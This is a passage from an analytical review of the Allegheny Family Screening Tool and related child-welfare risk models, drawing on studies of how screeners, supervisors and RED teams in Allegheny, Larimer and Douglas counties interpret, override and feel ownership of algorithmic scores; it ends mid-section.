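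The disagreement is partly about what the score was for. One county employee expected it to help mainly with borderline cases. The evaluators responded that it was meant to be used for decisions on every General Protective Services referral. Oh also notes that use varied widely among screeners who said they understood the tool, and argues that the county must change the tool's design to make decisions more accurate and consistent. But if the score is optional, variation is to be expected, and the seven people who nearly always use it and the five who rarely do may all be exercising the discretion the county said they had.

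Screeners suggested ways the county could have prepared them better, such as having intake staff test the tool before the launch, or at least giving screeners a say in its design. Some felt they had too little say in the tool they would be using, even though the county had given them a larger role in each decision. This may partly explain the low buy-in.

### Eubanks and the county's reply

Virginia Eubanks (2018), a political scientist, took a much harsher view of the AFST after reporting on it for a year. The county had invited her into the agency, and the tool is one of three case studies in her book *Automating Inequality*. *Wired* published an excerpt in January 2018, the same month as the Hornby Zeller evaluation. On 31 January, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a reply alleging "numerous inaccuracies", and Eubanks answered it in February.

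One dispute was about whether the system or a person makes the decision. Eubanks had written that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation", and the county called this false. She replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor overrides it. Both were describing the mandatory screen-in, and both were partly right, because a person could stop the investigation but nobody had to choose to start it. The county's use of the word "mandatory" also encouraged her interpretation.

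According to Eubanks, the county's reply acknowledged that staff screened out 30 percent of the cases that the tool placed at highest risk. She described these as "thrown out as baseless" and took them as a sign of an unacceptable error rate. But nobody had investigated these referrals, so nobody had established that the allegations were baseless or that the scores were wrong. The figure is better evidence that supervisors still had discretion, since they were rejecting a substantial share of the highest scores. It doesn't show how they felt about doing so, or about the other 70 percent.

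Eubanks's main objection was that the county holds data on families who use public services but not on those who pay for private help. She understood the reply to mean that using public services raised the score for 55 percent of families. This partly supports the screener who complained that the tool could not account for services that were helping a family. A screener might see a mother's treatment as a reason to worry less, even though the record of it raised the score, at least under Version 1.

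Eubanks also asked whether the county planned to restrict discretion. She quoted a New York Times Magazine report, *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018), which said that screeners and supervisors would have "less discretion to override the tool's recommendations". The rules that followed in December 2018 were mixed, since Version 2 added the low-risk default but put an age limit on the high-risk default.

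## Observing screeners and supervisors at work in Allegheny County

The surveys of 2016 and 2017 recorded what screeners said they did with the score. In July 2021, when staff had been using the AFST for almost five years, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and two other universities watched them work at the hotline office. Kawakami and colleagues published the results in 2022 and call theirs the first in-depth qualitative study of how workers use the tool. They studied how much workers relied on the score and why. They did not set out to measure how much workers felt the decision was their own, so their evidence on that is partly direct quotation and partly inference.

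### Two visits and 21 scored decisions

Over two visits within two weeks, the team spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The researchers sat with workers as apprentices might, asked them to think aloud as they made decisions, and asked no questions while a caller was on the line. Much of a screener's day doesn't involve a score. Of the 32 calls the team watched screeners take, 7 led to a recommendation made with the AFST. The researchers also watched two of the supervisors use the tool for a total of an hour and a half, during which they made 14 decisions, about one every six minutes.

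The direct evidence consists of 21 scored decisions in one office. The rest comes from interviews, which averaged 47 minutes and included all four supervisors, a group the earlier surveys had left out. All four had at least five years in the post, and three had made screening decisions without the score. Kawakami and colleagues printed the most sensitive quotations without speaker codes, in case coworkers recognised the speakers. That was sensible in a small office, but it means readers can't tell how many different people complained about management.

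In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used the same visits to help explain patterns in the county's decision records, and described further referrals that the team watched.

### What workers knew and the model didn't

Workers who went against a score usually cited something they knew about the caller or the household. One screener recalled a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of the child's father. He was in jail and had no contact with the child, and nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the default. In another case the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no data on the visit, and staff screened the referral in.

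Workers also judged whether a recorded fact still mattered. The researchers watched a screener set aside a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study that shares the paper's title, quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The screener was asking whether this old conviction posed any risk in this home, while a statistical model can only give it the weight that such convictions have had on average.

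Screeners sometimes disagreed sharply with the score. In one referral that Cheng and colleagues describe, a judge had told the agency to look into a family after their child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had several earlier referrals and more than 50 contacts with public behavioural health services, so the screener predicted a high score, and it was 20. The screener still wanted to close the referral, because the child was already locked up and an investigation would have achieved nothing. In another referral, a friend had reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children. The score was 11. The screener recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, the younger children's ages, an earlier truancy report and untreated dental problems, and said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

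Custody disputes came up repeatedly, and staff spoke of "retaliation reports", in which separated parents keep reporting each other. Each call adds to the family's count of referrals, and one screener said the score would eventually be high enough to call for accepting the report regardless of what was in it. Dropping the re-referral model had reduced this problem but not removed it, because Version 2 still used past referrals as an input. During the visits, a screener reviewed a referral from a divorced couple who had reported each other three times. Investigators had substantiated none of the reports, and the screener thought they were probably false.

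This is good evidence that workers formed views for their own reasons, but weaker evidence that those views were correct. Workers chose which past cases to describe, and nobody traced what later happened to the children. A screener might also dismiss a caller as a vengeful ex-husband when his report is true.

Staff often shared the judgement with colleagues. The county assigns one screener and one supervisor to a referral, but staff sat close together, overheard each other's calls and asked for opinions. A supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to explain it. Another called the work "a group effort". Sharing a hard decision may make it easier to reject a score, but it may also leave it unclear who made the decision. Screeners also had a reason unrelated to the model to feel little ownership. One said, "I have very limited power",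 because the supervisor makes the final decision.

### Guessing games and reruns

Staff remembered training on how to run the tool but little training on its inputs, which they tried to work out for themselves. Screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they used to bet informally on the score. A screener would research the family, start the report, notice a long history and guess a number before running the tool, so she had her own expectation when the score appeared.

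Screeners and supervisors also ran the tool more than once on the same referral. They would leave out a family member, then put the person back and compare the scores. They couldn't experiment much beyond this without spoiling the official record. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran an old truancy case with new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse, and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Experiences like these made some workers think the tool was unreliable, and the screener who had been wrong about allegations compared using it to "religious faith".

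The county had told staff little about the model, partly to stop them from manipulating it, but they probed it anyway. One worker admitted not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, if this would raise the score unfairly. This is a mild form of the manipulation the county feared, but it's also one of the few ways a worker can get her own reading of a case into the score.

The workers' theories about the model were roughly right. The published documentation broadly supports their belief that earlier referrals, criminal records and younger children raised the score. They also thought that every extra person raised it, but while additional parents or alleged perpetrators do, additional children lower it. One supervisor still named public assistance as a driver of high scores more than two years after the county had removed welfare records from the model. A supervisor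 who uses her own judgement to discount a score for this reason may be correcting an error that no longer exists. She could still be partly right, since other records in the model are correlated with poverty.

A worker can know that the score estimates removal within two years without knowing which records produce it. This could explain why, in the earlier survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, 94 percent of screeners said they understood what the score predicted, while staff in 2021 were guessing at how the model worked. One screener in 2021 asked the interviewer how the tool worked, and another wondered whether dead relatives could affect a score. At least some of the 2021 screeners did know that the score estimated removal.

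In the survey, 89 percent said they understood the data behind the score, which is harder to reconcile with what the researchers heard. Staff turnover may explain part of the gap, because five of the nine screeners had joined after the launch. The county had also replaced the model between the survey and the 2021 research. The 2021 evidence is stronger than the survey's self-ratings because Kawakami and colleagues listened to workers explain actual scores and could check the explanations against the model's documentation.

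### Immediate safety and risk over two years

Even workers who knew exactly what the model predicted often thought it predicted the wrong thing. When they decided about a referral, they looked for present danger. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether the parents had drug or alcohol problems. Cheng and colleagues never saw a worker try to predict removal from home, which the model predicts over a two-year period. They point out that a child with no food in the house would starve sooner than that.

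One screener said that the risk of removal within two years was often not "super relevant to the decision that is needed". Some workers also thought removal was a poor sign of abuse. A screener claimed that most placements followed conflicts between parents and children, such as when a teenager tells the police she doesn't feel safe at home and the court has to place her somewhere. Cheng and colleagues did not verify this. Another screener said that only the agency can remove children, so investigating a family itself makes removal more likely. The same screener had always heard that the tool would find families who slip through the cracks, but thought it kept flagging families with long histories, who were "tripping on every single crack".

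Managers had explained this resistance as a lack of trust. In a 2018 New York Times article by Hurley, a deputy director of the department said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, and that getting them to trust the score was "a process". Kawakami and colleagues think this explanation misses much of the disagreement. Some workers rejected the idea of screening on long-term risk, and proof that the model predicts removal accurately would not change their minds. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how. If a screener judges that two siblings are safe tonight and then sees a score of 17, she needs to know how much weight to give risk over the next two years relative to their safety tonight. The county describes the score only as additional information, which doesn't help her decide.

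The clearest example again involved truancy. A supervisor said that missing school doesn't put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk, and that high scores in these cases come from the child's contact with other programmes. The supervisor was explaining why there was no case for investigating, so the county's hospital evidence about such teenagers didn't address the objection.

The mismatch affects workers' ownership of the decision. A worker can set a score aside without feeling that she has rejected expert evidence, because the evidence concerns something else. But if she follows the score, she opens an investigation for a reason she doesn't consider valid.

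### Monthly meetings about overrides

Several screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. They had attended, or heard about, monthly meetings at which an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Workers did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching" to make sure staff assigned most high-risk protocol cases for investigation.

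The county had said that it reviewed every override, but not who reviewed them. The workers' accounts partly answer that question, and suggest that the discussion they noticed was about how often supervisors overrode the score. A monthly rate doesn't show whether a supervisor had good reasons for her eight overrides or was careless each time. She can tell from it that she may have made too many, but not which ones were mistakes.

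The study establishes that staff perceived a limit and that some of them acted on that perception, but it is unclear whether the pressure changed many decisions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that staff agreed with 61 percent of automatic screen-ins from December 2016 to November 2018 and rejected about four in ten, so overrides were evidently routine in those years. However, that figure covers Version 1, and the researchers give no comparable rate for 2021. They also report no case of the county punishing a worker for overriding. The department has legitimate reasons to monitor the override rate, because a very high rate could mean that the threshold is in the wrong place.

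### Being accused of not using the tool

Some screeners and supervisors said that they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgement. One gave the example of a report with a minor allegation and no safety concerns, where the family's history still triggers the high-risk protocol. The screener asks whether she has to assign it, and they talk it through because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

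Under the written rules, a supervisor who overrides a default has still used the tool, because she ran it, considered the result and recorded why she disagreed. The worker quoted here feared that managers would treat disagreement as failure to use the tool. The consultants' proposed target for use of the score had encouraged a similar confusion in 2018.

These admissions are the study's most direct evidence of lost ownership. A worker who assigns a case she believes should be closed has signed a decision she disagrees with. Workers probably didn't admit this to please the researchers or their employer, since it makes them look compliant and the office heavy-handed. How often it happened is unknown. Kawakami and colleagues don't describe seeing any supervisor do this with a high-risk protocol case, and people who regret a decision may exaggerate how little choice they had.

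### Written reasons that nobody seemed to read

The developers required written reasons for overrides partly to slow supervisors down and make them reflect. Staff found the requirement tedious and saw no value in it. One supervisor said writing these "narratives" was a waste of time, because there was usually no sign that anyone had read and considered them. Some workers accepted a high-risk default they disagreed with to avoid the extra work.

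Writing down reasons for overrides might have strengthened supervisors' sense of ownership over their decisions if it had worked as intended. To explain why a family doesn't need an investigation, a supervisor has to work out what she thinks and put her name to it. But answering for a decision usually also requires someone to listen to the explanation, and these supervisors felt that managers ignored their reasons and noticed only how many overrides they made.

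The supervisor complained about a lack of acknowledgement, so someone on the analytics team may have read every word without replying, and the supervisor would not have known.

### Feedback and the reply that the score was right

Workers could also send questions and comments to the AFST's maintainers through a field in the tool. They said that when the maintainers did reply, they usually defended the score. One worker said, "We are told why we're wrong", and felt that the maintainers never considered whether staff had noticed something the algorithm missed. Others described the replies as unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile. Some had stopped commenting, and one participant said "there's no point".

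The maintainers may often have been correct. If a supervisor objects to a score of 19 for a truant teenager, they could accurately reply that teenagers with similar records do have a high rate of removal. That wouldn't satisfy her if she meant that a high removal rate gave the agency no reason to investigate. The maintainers might then think she doesn't understand statistics, and she might think they don't understand her job.

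Workers said they discussed the tool's behaviour critically with colleagues less often than before, and believed they disagreed with it less. They attributed this to getting used to the tool and giving up hope of improving it. They were relying on memory over several years, so their account needs to be tested against the decision records. If they were right, a fall in overrides would be a poor measure of growing trust, because resignation would produce the same fall.

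One screener connected the lack of explanation with who was in charge, saying that knowing the three main influences on a score could make the tool "feel collaborative versus telling me what to do".

### Supervisors between administrators and caseworkers

The caseworkers who investigate screened-in referrals put opposing pressure on supervisors. One supervisor, who had screened in high-risk protocol cases under pressure and against their own judgement, said caseworkers had complained about having to investigate them. The supervisor found this "tricky". Caseworkers never see the score, so the supervisor could not easily explain where the decision had come from.

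Withholding the score from caseworkers protects families from biased investigations, but it puts the supervisor in an awkward position. When a caseworker receives a thin complaint about missed school, the decision to investigate appears to be the supervisor's alone. She has to defend it as her own judgement, even though she may have made it because of a default and a monthly meeting. If she overrides the default instead, the caseworker has nothing to object to, but the supervisor has to write reasons and adds one to the month's total of overrides.

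Concern for caseworkers also influenced decisions where there was no default. The researchers watched the same supervisor screen out a referral with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. No rule or score required this, so the decision was the supervisor's own. But workload is not evidence about a child's safety, so some departures from the score have less to do with knowledge of the family than workers' explanations suggest. A screener guessed that following the tool alone would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers, though nobody tested this estimate.

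One screener suspected that a supervisor who rejected a screener's recommendation and followed the score might be complying with "directives from administration". A screener who suspects this has less reason to feel that her recommendation counted. Three screeners and a supervisor wished that the tool would help them justify a decision to the people it affected, instead of only giving a number.

### The screener who changed a recommendation

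Many workers said that the score played a minor part in their decisions, and some said it played none. One screener often agreed with it but said "I decide whatever I think". Another hated it and thought it should have no role. A third said it had never changed their recommendation. During the observations, the researchers saw this screener intend to screen a referral out, run the AFST, see a high score and switch to screening it in. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it".

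No rule said so, because the score was below the mandatory threshold. The screener felt bound where the county had left full discretion.

At least one supervisor described a similar threshold, telling the researchers that with a score of 16 "per the computer we have to assign that family", but added that supervisors did not in fact do so. A score of 16 sets no default, but both workers seem to have read a high score as an instruction, and they differed in whether they followed it.

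Several explanations could reconcile the screener's statement with her actions. She may have forgotten earlier changes or never noticed them. She may also not count entering a screen-in out of obligation as changing her mind, because her opinion of the family stayed the same. In that case, she could be right that the score had never altered her judgement, even though it had altered a recommendation. She might also have followed the score more carefully than usual because a researcher studying the AFST was sitting beside her.

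Kawakami and colleagues conclude that some of the workers who said the score didn't influence them may be underestimating its influence. This caution is reasonable, but they describe only one such contradiction, which can't show that the other workers were mistaken. Seven observed recommendations with scores, and one switch among them, are also far too few to estimate how often screeners change their recommendations.

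The episode limits what self-reports can establish. A worker is the best source on whether her decisions feel like her own, but a much poorer one on whether they would have turned out differently without the score. The same limit applies to the earlier surveys, including the answers of screeners who expected the tool to have no effect on practice, and to workers who complained of pressure, since they can't be sure that they would have closed those referrals if nobody had been counting.

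### Workers who wanted the score

All four supervisors, and four of the nine screeners, said the score helped them when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. One supervisor described a referral that seemed "iffy" but should "definitely" go to an investigator once the score came back high. Another found the score useful for allegations of physical discipline, where it can be hard to say whether a parent has gone too far. These workers chose when to rely on the score and could say why, so it is reasonable to think they still regarded the decisions as theirs. This is less clear for the screener who usually followed the score more "if you're in a hurry", because she would not have had time to form her own view.

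Some screeners also used the score as a check on their own judgment. One gave it more weight in reports of dirty homes, where it is hard to separate danger to the children from a stranger's distaste for how a family lives, knowing that personal bias might lead to the wrong answer. Yet this was the same screener who wanted the tool to be more collaborative and doubted that removal was the right thing to predict.

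Another screener remembered being surprised by supervisors' decisions before the AFST and thought the office had since become somewhat more consistent, as the county had intended. A screener who can predict supervisors' decisions may feel that her recommendation carries more weight, even if each supervisor has a little less freedom.

The score was least useful in the middle of its range. Workers found scores between about 10 and 14 hard to interpret and generally ignored them, and one screener recalled a supervisor swearing about these "yellow reports". Workers who were unsure about a case most wanted help, but the score helped them mainly when it was clearly high or low.

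### The county's response

In its 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services drew two rather different lessons from the study. In one passage, it cites the workers' reasoning about allegations as evidence that staff use the tool prudently and that the tool has not overridden human participation. In a later passage on how screeners "think" the AFST is being used, it acknowledges that some screeners felt pressured to follow the score and that workers felt the county discounted their feedback.

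The review presents such perceptions as often quite different from the tool's actual effects. That may be fair for mistaken ideas about the model's inputs, which documentation can correct, but it fits the complaints about pressure less well. If a supervisor investigates a family because she fears an accusation, the pressure has affected a decision whether or not anyone would have accused her. The county could also have settled whether a limit existed. It wrote that supervisors override defaults "regularly", which suggests it tolerates the practice, but it gave no acceptable rate and did not discuss the monthly meetings.

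Besides the training module and individual feedback on overrides, the county was considering showing several scores for different outcomes instead of one. This could help workers who see little use in a prediction of removal, if one of the new outcomes were closer to the dangers they look for. The feedback could help or hurt. Kawakami and colleagues had recommended that agencies work out with their staff what counts as a good decision before measuring anyone against it, but the county's list of plans does not include this. If the county judges overrides only by whether a court later removed the child, a supervisor who closes a truancy referral may be told again that the score was right.

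## Asking workers to try changed designs

The Allegheny County workers who criticised the AFST in July 2021 also had ideas for changing it. During the same two visits, researchers asked nine screeners and three supervisors about ten possible changes. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports their reactions. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a set of explanation screens with screeners in Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a similar score. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked parents and child welfare workers whether agencies should use predictive risk models at all.

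People in these studies asked to understand how the model reached a score, to change the information that went into it, and to have a say in whether and how the agency used it. An agency could grant one of these requests and refuse the others. For example, a screener might get a full explanation of a score of 19 and still have no way to correct the score.

### Understanding a score

In Larimer County, a team decides on most referrals. Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors there, and found that a team spends five to ten minutes on a referral and only the last minute or two of that on the decision. In a practice session, three teams each decided seven to nine real past referrals using a score that, like the AFST's, predicted removal and was on the same scale.

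The researchers identified four problems. The teams didn't trust the score and tended to disregard it when it contradicted them. They had no clear way to resolve these disagreements, so they sometimes ignored the score and sometimes looked for reasons it might be right. They were unsure what the score meant for their decision, and they worried that people would see the number and stop thinking critically. One team wished they "knew how we got to the score".

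Zytek and colleagues had drawn up a longer list of possible problems from earlier research, including a lack of accountability. They dismissed this one as irrelevant, reasoning that human decision-makers are always accountable in child welfare. Even if the rules do make workers accountable, workers may not feel answerable. The questionnaire in the later test covered screeners' confidence, their trust in the score and its effect on their decision, but not whether the decision felt like theirs.

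The researchers designed five screens to address the four problems. The main one listed the factors behind a child's score, with a bar showing how much each had raised or lowered it. For instance, an infant's age might raise the score, and a short history of referrals might lower it. Another screen, the "sandbox", let users change up to four factors and see the new score. Two more described the model in general and its record on past cases. The fifth showed what had happened to similar children. The researchers left it out of the test after screeners warned that judging a family by similar past cases could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies.

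Thirteen screeners then tried the remaining screens on written referrals, making 73 case analyses in all. They marked the list of factors as helpful in 67 analyses (92 percent) and the sandbox in 12 (16 percent). Nobody chose the screen that ranked the model's factors by overall importance; screeners wanted to know about the particular child and had little interest in the model.

The screeners also seem to have relied mainly on their own judgement. They reported relying on the score "a lot" or "a great deal" in about 16 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for a group of data and social scientists who had never screened a referral. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it matched their own view, so the list of factors may have helped them mostly when they already agreed with the score and had less need of help. The researchers used artificial data for the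 factors, which didn't always fit the written referral, and they did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved. One of them, Rhema Vaithianathan, had also developed the county's model, so the project was always likely to look for a better way to present the score.

Workers in Allegheny County had used a score for years without such a list. Kawakami and colleagues give counts for five of their ten ideas, and not everyone had time to consider every idea.

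| Proposed change | Workers asked | Found it at least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove information used in the score | 8 | 8 |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 7 | 6 |
| List what the model did and did not consider | 8 | 6 |
| Show outcomes of similar past cases | 9 | 6 |
| Give workers feedback on their past decisions | 6 | 4 |

The workers who liked the lists of factors wanted more than the factors' names. One screener saw an example that cited a mother's fourth referral and asked what was in the reports, since all four calls might concern the same incident. A supervisor wanted to know how much weight the model gave to public assistance. A better explanation of the model could answer the supervisor's question but not the screener's, which was about the family.

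Workers in the office disagreed about the value of seeing similar past cases. One screener thought that trends and facts from other cases would back up a recommendation. A supervisor rejected the idea: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." That objection also applies to any statistical score, because all such scores rest on comparing a family with earlier ones.

Workers also had mixed reactions to a curve showing the model's uncertainty. Two supervisors said they would just read off the peak. A warning that a case was unusual, or that data was missing, made more sense to them. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems whose score was low, apparently because the child's treatment was in another county and missing from the model's data. Staff screened the referral in despite the score.

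All this mainly concerns comprehension, since a supervisor who knows why a score is high still faces the same default and the same override form. It also bears on ownership in one way. A supervisor in the study said that knowing a score included factors that shouldn't count would help justify disagreeing with it. But Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on an algorithm even when it was badly wrong. A supervisor who has just read ten plausible reasons for a score of 19 may find it harder to close the referral.

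### Changing what goes into it

The only idea that everyone liked came from a screener who wanted to take things out of the score and "kinda play with it". The researchers developed this partly as a way to learn how the model behaved, but workers saw it as a way to correct the score. A supervisor wanted to allow for a father who went to jail ten years ago and is now "a productive citizen". Others said the county's procedure made them include dead relatives and family members with no part in the child's life, and they wanted to leave these people out.

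This request is more directly relevant to ownership of the decision, because the worker would help produce the score she and her supervisor consider. It could also shift authority within the office. Suppose removing the father's old record lowers a score from 19 to 16. If the county applied its high-risk protocol to the adjusted score, nobody would need to override a default or give a written reason. A screener, who has no power to override, could then get much the same result by editing the inputs.

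Workers seem to have seen the danger. Two screeners were at first unsure whether they should make such changes, and one wondered if they were "educated enough". Both suggested that the supervisor should see the original score next to the adjusted one. A supervisor proposed a text box where workers would have to explain each change, partly to make them think about whether it was justified. This proposal is surprising because supervisors in the same office had called their own written reasons for overrides a waste of time. But these explanations would have an obvious reader, the supervisor deciding that referral.

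The county worried that staff would manipulate the model's inputs, which was one reason it didn't show them the weights. That worry has some basis. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes caseworkers who often altered scores on a form for assessing children's mental health needs, because the scores affected foster parents' pay and good homes were scarce. Allegheny screeners have no such payments to secure, but they may well want to avoid a high-risk default they consider absurd.

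If the county granted the request to explain each score, a screener could use what she learned to steer later ones, perhaps without anyone noticing. If it granted the request to let her adjust scores openly, the file would contain both numbers and her reason for the change. That record would be better evidence of what she did, although it wouldn't reveal a name she never entered. Refusing both requests hasn't stopped workers from experimenting with reruns. Kawakami and colleagues leave open which mix of control and accountability would correct the model's mistakes without removing its useful disagreements with staff.

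### Having a say in whether and how agencies use it

Stapleton and colleagues asked 35 people the prior question in seven online workshops. Most were caseworkers or parents whom an agency had investigated, and some were both. The researchers worked independently of any agency and explained how predictive risk models work before asking for opinions and alternatives. They recruited through personal contacts and a parents' organisation, so strong critics may be over-represented. They did not seek out hotline staff or users of a particular tool.

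Of the 32 who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and 5 agreed. Respondents suggested alternatives including smaller caseloads, more time for each decision, better supervision of new staff and decisions by teams. One caseworker said that good social workers already know which of their cases are high-risk. A therapist praised a questionnaire on suicide risk because the answers prompt a person to think about the next step and discuss it with a team. A clearer display of the AFST score would not provide this kind of help to someone who wants it.

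Other participants would keep prediction but use it for other purposes. A caseworker and an administrator suggested a tool to advise teachers and others who must report suspected abuse on when not to call the hotline. Several people wanted to use the data to judge agencies. The head of a private agency said that six open cases on a family meant six times "where we weren't helpful".

Workers in the workshops also feared that a model would add to the blame they faced if they disagreed with it. One caseworker imagined the reaction after a child's death: "this tool told you that this family needed X, Y, Z". Her example was hypothetical, but it suggests that a worker can feel less free to decide and still feel no less answerable for the decision. A better explanation of the score wouldn't necessarily help her, because having the reasons for a score of 19 on file would make it easier to argue that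 she had been warned.

Having a say could help more if workers could settle in advance what counts as a reasonable disagreement. But the workshop participants mostly wanted families, rather than workers, to have more control over policy and technology, which could reduce workers' discretion. Some participants objected to the models because the models still left room for caseworkers' biases. Parents with a veto might get rid of the score, or they might keep it and set stricter limits on what a screener can do. Participants who disliked the agency did not always dislike the tools. Two wanted to abolish the child welfare system but keep a place for predictive models, and one parent wanted the reverse.

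In Allegheny County, workers made a narrower request. They wanted a say in what the model predicts and how good decisions are measured. The researchers had shown them a method that checked screening decisions against later removals and re-referrals. One screener objected that the point of screening a family in is to avoid a removal, so a removal doesn't necessarily show that the decision was right. A supervisor wanted to count only what happened within 90 days, because a child may enter care much later for a reason nobody could have foreseen, such as a single mother's death. The supervisor was in effect arguing that a screening worker's responsibility for what happens to a child has a limit.

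Another supervisor saw their responsibility as ending much earlier. Asked about feedback on past decisions, this supervisor said of referrals that had left the call centre, "Once it's out of here, it's out of my hands." The remark is unusually direct evidence about responsibility from someone with authority to make the final screening decision. However, it concerns what happens after that decision, and the supervisor cited the number of referrals, not the score, as the reason. The supervisor may still have felt responsible for the decision to investigate, though not for what the investigator did.

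That supervisor and one of the screeners also feared that managers would use the feedback to assess them, even though the researchers had asked them to imagine that nobody else would see it. Other workers welcomed feedback as a chance to learn from mistakes or spot their own biases. Screeners will probably have both reactions to the county's later plan to give them individual feedback on overrides.

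In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of support with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned about keeping some families involved for too long. They tested whether language models could compare caseworkers' notes with the goals in a family's service plan. The models could help flag progress or gaps, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where practitioners would most want help. The research concerns open cases rather than hotline calls. A reminder that nobody has followed up a goal leaves the caseworker to decide what to do, but it may also give her manager a new way to check on her.

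### Reactions to a sketch

Kawakami and colleagues did not build working versions of their ideas, so a worker who called one helpful was predicting how she would use it. The Larimer County study suggests caution about such predictions. Screeners there had said in interviews that they were interested in "what-if" explanations, but once they had the sandbox, they found it helpful in fewer than one case in six. They had also told the researchers that it might be more useful for reviewing decisions afterwards.

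The sandbox result doesn't refute the eight Allegheny workers who wanted control over inputs, because the sandbox only previewed a different score. The workers imagined adding what they knew about a family to a score their colleagues would see. However, they were responding to a drawing, not handling a real call. Allegheny County's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) reports that the intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, so a screener who likes the idea of adjusting a score and explaining why may rarely do it when busy.

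The interviews also left out office politics. Workers believed that the analytics team counted their overrides each month. In an interview, they could say that they would remove an old conviction from a score without knowing whether the team would start counting those adjustments too. If it did, some would probably leave the score unchanged.

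## Transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County

The Allegheny County interviews relied on what workers remembered or imagined doing with a score. Douglas County, Colorado, agreed to film its screening meetings, so researchers could study what workers said to each other about scores while deciding on real referrals. Eiermann and colleagues published their analysis of the transcripts in January 2026. The workers made screening decisions as a team, and the score did not determine a default decision.

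### When the team sees the score

Douglas County is a wealthy suburb of Denver. State rules require it to use RED teams (short for "read, evaluate, direct"), which handled about 85 percent of referrals before the county had a risk score. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the teams work. Two or three teams meet each morning to go through the previous day's referrals. Each has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and the members change daily. The team has to reach a consensus, which its supervisor then approves. If it wants to screen out a child under six, a second supervisor reviews the decision.

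The county debated when to show teams the score. Showing it first might save time and reduce confirmation bias, but staff worried that teams would screen in a referral with a high score without further thought. During a four-week trial, teams saw the score first in the early weeks and only after a preliminary decision in the later weeks. The county chose to show the score after the preliminary decision.

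Unlike an Allegheny supervisor facing the high-risk default, a RED team has already made its decision when the score appears, and that decision stands unless someone on the team reopens it.

The score predicts removal, as the AFST's does, and uses the same scale. At the time of the recordings, even a child with the highest score, 20, had only a 35 percent chance of removal within two years. In a three-hour training session, staff learned that the score did not mandate any response and did not reflect the current allegations.

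### 41 recordings and 207 referrals

The county introduced the tool in February 2019 in a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a project page by the tool's developers. An administrator used an online randomiser each morning to decide which teams would see scores. Cameras recorded 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. Teams discussed 207 referrals in those 41 meetings, between one and ten per meeting.

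Only some of these teams had access to scores, and Eiermann and colleagues do not say how many of the 207 referrals had one. Even teams with access sometimes had no score, because the software did not produce one for calls that arrived after 5 pm.

Research assistants timed each stage of the discussions. A referral took about 12 minutes on average, including 3 minutes on the family's past records, 4.5 on the new report and just under 3 on the initial deliberation. The researchers analysed what workers said using open coding, grouping remarks into themes as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. They did this twice, independently, and resolved disagreements using written memos. They also ran a regression to test whether teams screened in more referrals when scores were higher.

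The themes concern how workers interpreted and used scores. None covers who felt responsible for a decision, so the evidence on that comes from remarks the researchers quoted for other reasons. The researchers also give few counts. For example, they report that "several" caseworkers made an argument, but they don't report how many disagreements with the score they found.

### Middle scores and extreme scores

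When a very high or very low score matched the team's decision, workers noted the agreement and moved on. One remarked that a low score after a decision to screen out "is nice". The researchers found no case of a team questioning a score that agreed with it. So the teams looked for the model's weaknesses only when they disagreed with its score. If a family scored 19 because of an irrelevant old record and the team already wanted to investigate, the team had no reason to look for the problem.

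Teams got little help from scores in the middle of the range, much like the Allegheny workers who ignored scores between about 10 and 14. One team had discussed a complicated referral and was still unsure what to do when it saw a score of 8. A member said the score was roughly how they were feeling too. In another meeting, a worker called 12 "a very neutral number for me".

The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home. A team could have agreed on an acceptable chance of removal and investigated every family above it, but the researchers saw no team reason this way. As a result, some teams may have misread the scores. An 8 looks close to the middle of a 20-point scale, but children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal. The team that saw its 8 as neutral could have read it as mild support for screening out. Instead, its members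 got no help from the score in the kind of case where they wanted it.

### How teams explained a disagreement

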